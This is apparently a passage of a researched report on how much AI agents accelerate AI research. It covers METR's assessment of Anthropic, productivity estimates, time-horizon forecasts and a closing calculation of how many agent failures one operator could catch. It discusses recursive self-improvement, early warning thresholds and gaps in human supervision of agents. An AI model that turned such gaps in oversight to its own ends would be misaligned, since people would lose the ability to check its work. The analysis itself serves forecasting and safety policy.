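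The difference affects how many people a pipeline needs. The invoice-query project took five people. At 1.7x, three could do it in the same time, and at 4x, little more than one. But both figures are averages, so we can't tell from them whether the data engineer could also do the evaluation researcher's job. People may also refuse to trade away colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, which would make OpenAI's figure too low.

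### Why people misjudge their own speed

The best-known evidence against self-reports is a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

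A developer who believes a ten-hour task took eight hours, when it took 11.9, overestimates her speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their 4x would really be about 2.7x. We have no good reason to expect exactly the same error from different people with much better tools, but the comparison shows how large an honest mistake can be.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a later experiment in which developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which it helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. As agents improve, this kind of trial becomes harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without them.

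In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

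Small samples are a particular problem when the important answer is rare. If none of 15 respondents think a model could replace a researcher, up to about 18% of all staff could still think so without that result being very surprising. If one of the 15 never answered the question, the limit rises to 19%. Counting that person anyway changes the statistics very little, but such an error makes readers wonder how carefully anyone checked the rest.

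METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

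### What "four times as productive" could mean

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also reported a 4x productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the claim was alarming if true, but too vague to interpret. At least four different things could produce a 4x figure.

| Meaning | What it would take to match the help from AI |
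|---|---|
| Serial speed-up | Everyone does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings |
| Parallel speed-up | The company has four times as many similar employees |
| Speed-up on current work | Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI |
| Share of the work | AI does three quarters of it |

A serial speed-up of 4x is worth much more than a parallel one, because four people can't finish a chain of dependent experiments four times as fast as one. A speed-up measured on researchers' current work is worth even less, because that work can include tasks they wouldn't have done without an agent. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for 40 plots, but would have made only the four most useful ones by hand. She gets ten times as many plots, but the other 36 may teach her almost nothing.

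Redwood Research guessed that the serial speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.55x, and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. It had low confidence in these numbers, but thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people had spent answering it, and give the views of named leaders on a precisely defined measure. It would prefer to ask employees who understand these definitions and have thought about forecasting, even though they would be an unrepresentative sample. That seems sensible, because a larger poll gives a more precise average, but the average means little if half of the respondents have a serial speed-up in mind and the others are thinking of how much faster they finished a recent task, such as making plots.

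### The bottleneck formula

A speed-up on one part of a job makes less difference to the whole. If a fraction f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a project has 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes 6.25 hours, and the whole project takes 56.25. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other 50 hours remain. For the whole project to go four times as fast, AI would have to make 86% of the work eight times as fast.

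Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code can't be put directly into this formula to show that its engineers are 1.8 times as productive, because s is the speed of coding and the eightfold rise is in the amount of code. If every project still needed the same amount of code, engineers who finished 1.8 times as many projects would write only 1.8 times as much code. Each project may instead now contain far more code. Some of that code replaces other work, such as a simulation that saves a week of argument, and some of it has little value.

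Thomas Kwa of METR tried to account for this in a July 2026 note. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In the simplest version of the model, research output is the square root of code output multiplied by the square root of everything else. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else improves, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

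The total gain stays close to 2.8 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have written eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for other things. If it is a good substitute, they would have moved nearly all their time into coding, so coding need only have become about four times as fast.

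The assumption about the value of each line is much weaker. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise in lines by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4 times, and the gain falls to 2.1 times. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. By the same square-root rule, the gain would then be 1.6 times, almost exactly Redwood Research's guess.

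Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and eight times by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa points out that wordiness can't explain much of that later increase unless the newer models were far wordier. Low-value code is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. That seems a little high for an estimate based only on line counts, but it leaves out any help with reading, analysis or planning.

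### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the speed of researchers doesn't double the speed at which models improve, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and part of each model's improvement comes from using more computing power for training. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its own figures on code and experiments.

Redwood Research roughly estimates that if researchers work L times as fast with the same chips for experiments, methods improve L^0.55 times as fast. Better methods account for about two thirds of overall progress and growth in training compute for the other third, so the overall speed-up is ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

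| Serial speed-up of researchers | Progress in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x (the disputed claim) | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

The system card said that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40x, about ten times the one observed. By Redwood Research's formula, 5.3x would be enough. Anthropic could still be right if its survey numbers are far higher than the true speed-up, so that staff would report 40x when they were really working five times as fast. But in that case the observed 4x would also overstate the serial speed-up.

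The exponent of 0.55 is uncertain. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a real 4x gain in researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. Even if we knew researchers' productivity exactly, we would still be very unsure of the pace of progress, which is a good reason to measure progress directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

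Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

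The public part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, a rise of 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it would give a ratio of 1.9. For unreleased models, METR used the date when most of Anthropic's staff got access. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. With the unreleased models included, a lasting increase in the rate looks more likely.

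| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2x; neither 1.3x nor 3x would be a surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Those assumptions matter because a benchmark index has no natural unit. Whether going from 50% to 70% on an easy test is as big a step as going from 10% to 30% on a hard one depends on an assumption about how much harder the second test is. METR tried several such assumptions, and most fitted the data about equally well. The resulting range goes as low as 1.1x, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

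METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the ratio. Anthropic's models also now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

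AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion concerns well-specified tasks, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. In most experiments on agents, models improved quickly at tasks with a clear answer and slowly at choosing research directions.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a figure it calls a guess. METR's main estimate is that the pace is 1.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

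Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the credit belongs to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji and estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

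Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks researchers may really have sped up by about that much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Since part of progress comes from training compute, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiment compute matter about equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup to perhaps 10x.

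Redwood Research's formula gives less extreme answers when run in the same direction. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of each acceleration and, unlike Cotra's final step, does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Acceleration of overall progress | AI's contribution alone | Serial speed-up of researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| 1.9x | 1.7x | 3.8x |
| 2.8x | 2.4x | 8.1x |

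METR's main estimate thus implies a speed-up close to the 4x that Redwood Research had doubted in the spring, though for better models and half a year later. The 1.4x estimate implies a speed-up closer to Kwa's figure. The match between Cotra's 10x and the Slack polls, which she finds striking, is weak evidence because her calculation could have given anything from about two to well over ten. METR's May survey also suggests that the speed-ups people report are larger than the gain in the value of their work.

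The assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Progress could double because agents help several hundred researchers, even if all of those researchers are still needed. METR's assessment also has no separate figures for data, training runs or evaluation, so it doesn't show which of these jobs one person could take over first.

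### What Anthropic removed

The redactions cover intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for estimating how many people a lab will need, and it is one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

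Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

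METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

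### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's scaling policy, its own set of rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold.

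The unpublished version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it put Anthropic's central estimate at just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

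Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The 1.9x figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If the index rose by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in its fastest sustained stretch, a current rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the policy's baseline. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and the company said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

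## When one person could run an entire training pipeline

Most published forecasts about automated AI research give a date for an AI system that could replace a lab's researchers, or for research with no people involved. Having one person run the whole pipeline is in one way an easier milestone, because that person can still choose the goal, correct the agents and reject results that look wrong. A lab reaches it when one person has time to do all the work still left for people.

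The closest descriptions of one person running an entire training pipeline give no date. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay about automation inside the labs, describes a brilliant researcher with an army of automated junior researchers to try countless versions of an idea. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A pipeline that once took 1,000 people would then take ten, or one at the higher ratio.

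### A single operator and full automation

Suppose training a model involves 100 kinds of task, and agents can do all except choosing the data mixture, judging odd loss curves and deciding whether a test result is believable. The pipeline isn't fully automated, but if those three tasks take six hours a day, one person who is good at all of them can already run it alone. Full automation requires agents that can do even the hardest task, while running the pipeline with one person requires only that she has the time and knowledge to do what the agents can't.

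Full automation could also arrive before one person can run the whole pipeline, because a lab can keep control of chips, credentials and approvals divided among its staff even when it no longer needs anyone's labour. Hyperdimensional predicts that while chips are scarce, labs will allocate them through bureaucracy and office politics, which seem much harder to automate than coding. An employee with perfect agents would still have to ask for chips. A correct forecast of full automation therefore gives the latest date by which one person could do without her colleagues' work, but she might still need their permission after that date.

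### What forecasters expect

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would advance deep learning and alignment "under human supervision", so at least one person would remain. March 2028 is a target, with no probability attached. OpenAI might also hold back once it had the ability. As Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports, the company says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. (Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI, which then does the same.)

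Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. His co-founder Jack Clark thinks there is a better than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He argues that agents can now do most of the engineering, and that most progress in the field comes from engineering. He is less sure about AI's creativity. Ten years after the Go program AlphaGo played its famously surprising Move 37, he sees no more impressive machine insight to replace it as the standard example.

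Clark also expects an easier milestone within a year or two: a non-frontier model training its successor from start to finish. This is probably the part of his forecast most relevant to a single operator, because if such a model could do this without human help, one person with agents could presumably have done the same job somewhat earlier.

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It uses two milestones:

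- *Automated Coder*: a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance of this milestone before 2029.

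Both definitions compare extreme choices that no company has to make. A lab with superhuman AI researchers could also keep all its human researchers, so it could pass the milestone without changing its headcount.

Others read METR's assessment in a similar way. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's measurements and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

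Todd's earlier date may be the best available guess for when one person could run a frontier lab's entire training pipeline, since that person would need agents that lead the work while she supervises. But the extrapolation starts from Anthropic's index, whose steep rise may partly reflect many tasks crossing the same threshold at once.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
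|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI autonomously builds its next generation | Possibly within one to two years |
| Clark | 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
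| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |

The agreement among the November forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on measurements of one company, and most rely on a single METR assessment whose best evidence is secret. If METR's figure is too high, most of the forecasts are wrong too.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, separates two conclusions that people have drawn from the assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he moved strongly towards early full automation, but only moderately towards an explosion in capabilities afterwards. An explosion requires a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, but that a shortage of chips for experiments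 could still weaken the second. A single operator needs only the first link, because she needs agents that can replace her colleagues, whether or not progress then speeds up.

### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which measures how difficult a task an agent can do by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on every task six times, and fits a curve for the probability p that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours:

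p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of what a lab employee does in four hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, and a program can score them. The people who set the times know no more about the project than a new hire would, so an experienced colleague would often be faster.

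An agent with a 50% success rate can still be quite consistent on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This helps a single operator, who can learn which tasks to keep for herself.

The length of the tasks AI models can finish has grown very fast. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

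To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose what horizon would count as automation. For the horizon to grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year, it must increase 50-fold, or double 5.6 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months and ends in July 2028. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate, it takes until early 2030.

The doubling time matters far more here than the horizon itself and is easier to estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this would shift the 2028 date by only about four months. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR (2026)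 expanded its task collection in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since then.

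It is even less clear which horizon would count as automation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

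By August the group had largely lost confidence in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. If engineers go from 1.5 times their old speed to 2 times, the next two doublings would bring them to 3 times and then 5 times. This measure is closer to what matters, but it depends on estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers, which range from less than twofold to twelvefold.

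### Why the horizon is becoming harder to measure

METR is also running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes even the expanded collection as nearly saturated. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a collection has only ten tasks of the relevant length, an agent that solves five of them might have a true success rate of 30% or 70%.

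Longer tasks are expensive to add. At $150 an hour, each human attempt at a week-long task costs $6,000, so three attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $900,000. By the time METR has the results, agents may have improved enough that it needs harder tasks again.

In November METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

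Given the result on evaluations, one person running the whole pipeline would have to design the tests herself or accept tests that experts would reject. Open-ended tasks also have no answer key, so METR needs people to judge the results, and the score depends on who judges.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI set its "research intern" goal in autumn 2025 and met it on time, by its own definition and measurements. The definition includes no minimum success rate. Even among four-to-eight-hour tasks, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third without help in October. Meeting the goal is some evidence that OpenAI's plans are realistic, but much weaker evidence that it will have an automated researcher by March 2028, because such a researcher has to do more than well-defined tasks.

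On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made a forecast that proved too cautious: the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and that by March her forecast felt much too conservative. The time horizon of one work week reported in November is right at the 40-hour mark, though METR had changed its tasks by then. Clark reports that she later thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable, which now looks a little too high.

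*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 on the quantitative measures in *AI 2027* was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this process would start 32 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21, in December 2027 rather than January. By the same calculation, it would end in May 2029.

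Nine months after that grading, the same group estimated that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the earlier result, which covered many measures besides research speedup. Still, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, and by November the group expected an even harder milestone in 2027. Shifts of a year or more suggest that the next major evidence could move the date just as far in either direction.

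### Why experts disagree

More data may not settle the matter. Experts at the July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed. The workshop report describes four such models. The last column below contains inferences from these models, not findings of the workshop.

| Model | What happens to AI research | A single operator |
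|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does ever more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next | Possible for a short time, before the lab needs nobody |
| Fizzle | AI does ever more of the work, but its abilities level off early | Possible, perhaps for years |
| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some activities, and the others hold up progress | Possible if the remaining work fits into one job |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Recedes as agents improve |

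People who disagree about the pace of AI progress can each explain away the other side's evidence. When the workshop took place, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, since coding may be unusually easy to specify and check.

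Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering at the lowest level, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the highest. Full automation requires AI to do the highest-level tasks, for which tests are scarce, so clear evidence of it may appear only shortly before it happens. A single operator could supply the strategy herself. The much better evidence about lower-level tasks is therefore more useful for judging whether one person could run a pipeline than for judging how close full automation is.

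### The sceptics' case

The strongest recent criticism concerns messy work. Toner and colleagues call tasks "messy" if they have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or have no clear measure of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmarks with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which would make the real horizons about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

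OpenAI's October success rates suggest something similar. They were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

Part of the gap comes from differences in what is measured. METR's human times come from people new to the project, so an insider might do a "26-hour" task much faster. Real requests also include some that are impossible or so vague that any assistant would need a correction. Naam discusses impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, is far ahead. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, which these differences don't easily explain. If researchers gave their agents harder work over those months,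 that could have slowed the measured growth, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

Another common objection is that agents lack research judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data might not give models the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress could stall until somebody has a new idea. This is a serious objection to forecasts of full automation, but it is weaker here because a single operator with good judgement can provide what the agents lack.

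Anthropic lists two limits on computing power, chip production and the electricity grid, among the things that could halt the trend. Amodei has put gains in the efficiency of AI training at about 400% a year. According to Hyperdimensional, if automation multiplied the number of researchers by ten, the rate might rise to 4,000%, but 800% or even 480% seems more plausible, since people may already have found most of the practical gains.

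A shortage of chips would slow progress and could delay superintelligence, but it wouldn't necessarily keep more people employed. It could make a single operator more practical, because one person can read all the results if a lab has only enough chips for 20 experiments a day, but not if it has enough for 2,000.

### How much work one person can supervise

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose an operator gives her agents 40 tasks a day, each of which would take a person about three hours. If the agents complete 46% of the tasks without help, about 22 need her attention. At 15 minutes each, she would spend about five and a half hours a day correcting them, provided she notices every failure. Doing all 40 tasks by hand would take about 120 hours, a day's work for 15 people.

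The same calculation works for teams of other sizes.

| People needed without agents | Three-hour tasks a day | Tasks that need help | Hours of corrections a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the invoice-query project) | 13 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 40 | 22 | 5.4 |
| 22 (the size of the ZGCM-1 team) | 59 | 32 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 2,667 | 1,440 | 360 |

On these assumptions, one person could just about supervise the work of 22 people. The ZGCM-1 team already used agents, so its real workload was probably larger. Hyperdimensional uses 1,000 research and engineering staff as an illustrative figure for a frontier lab, and supervising their work would take 45 people full time. One person could do it in an eight-hour day only if she made no more than 32 corrections, which would require agents to succeed 98.8% of the time.

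Fifteen minutes per failure may well be too optimistic. If she has to take over on five of the 22 failures and each takes three hours, her day grows from five and a half hours to more than 19. She would also have to switch between data, chips and test results all day. Failures often happen at the same time, too. When the cluster's storage breaks down, all 40 agents may need her within the same hour.

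Delegating smaller tasks wouldn't help if the curve through OpenAI's success rates is right. The curve gives 80% success on 16-minute tasks, so if she splits a three-hour task into 11 of these, she should expect about 2.2 failures, compared with 0.54 if she delegates it whole. She is better off delegating large tasks and accepting that many will fail, unless failures in large tasks are much harder to find or fix.

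Unnoticed failures are the greater danger, because they reduce her workload. If she misses 10% of failures, she spends about half an hour less on corrections but accepts two faulty results. The next table shows how this affects a model that depends on ten such results, assuming that errors are independent and her corrections are always right.

| Share of failures she misses | Faulty results accepted each day | Chance that all ten results are sound |
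|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 95% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 57% |
| 30% | 6.5 | 17% |

She could check all 40 results, but at five minutes each that would take three hours and 20 minutes and bring her day to almost nine hours, and five minutes is hardly enough to find a subtle fault in a dataset. A higher success rate would reduce both the time spent on corrections and the risk of missed faults. At 80%, only eight of the 40 tasks would fail, and correcting them would take two hours. With the same 10% miss rate, the chance that ten results are all sound would rise to 82%.

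This arithmetic leaves out some of the work in a frontier pipeline, such as deciding whether to stop a run that costs $20,000 an hour. But not everything a lab's 1,000 people do goes into one model. Much of it is research on ideas that fail, which someone repeating a known recipe can skip. Someone altering an existing model can skip nearly all of the lab's work. By the first table's estimate, the invoice-query project needs less than two hours of corrections a day at October's success rates. For a project of that size, the main remaining obstacles are access to the model and other people's approval.
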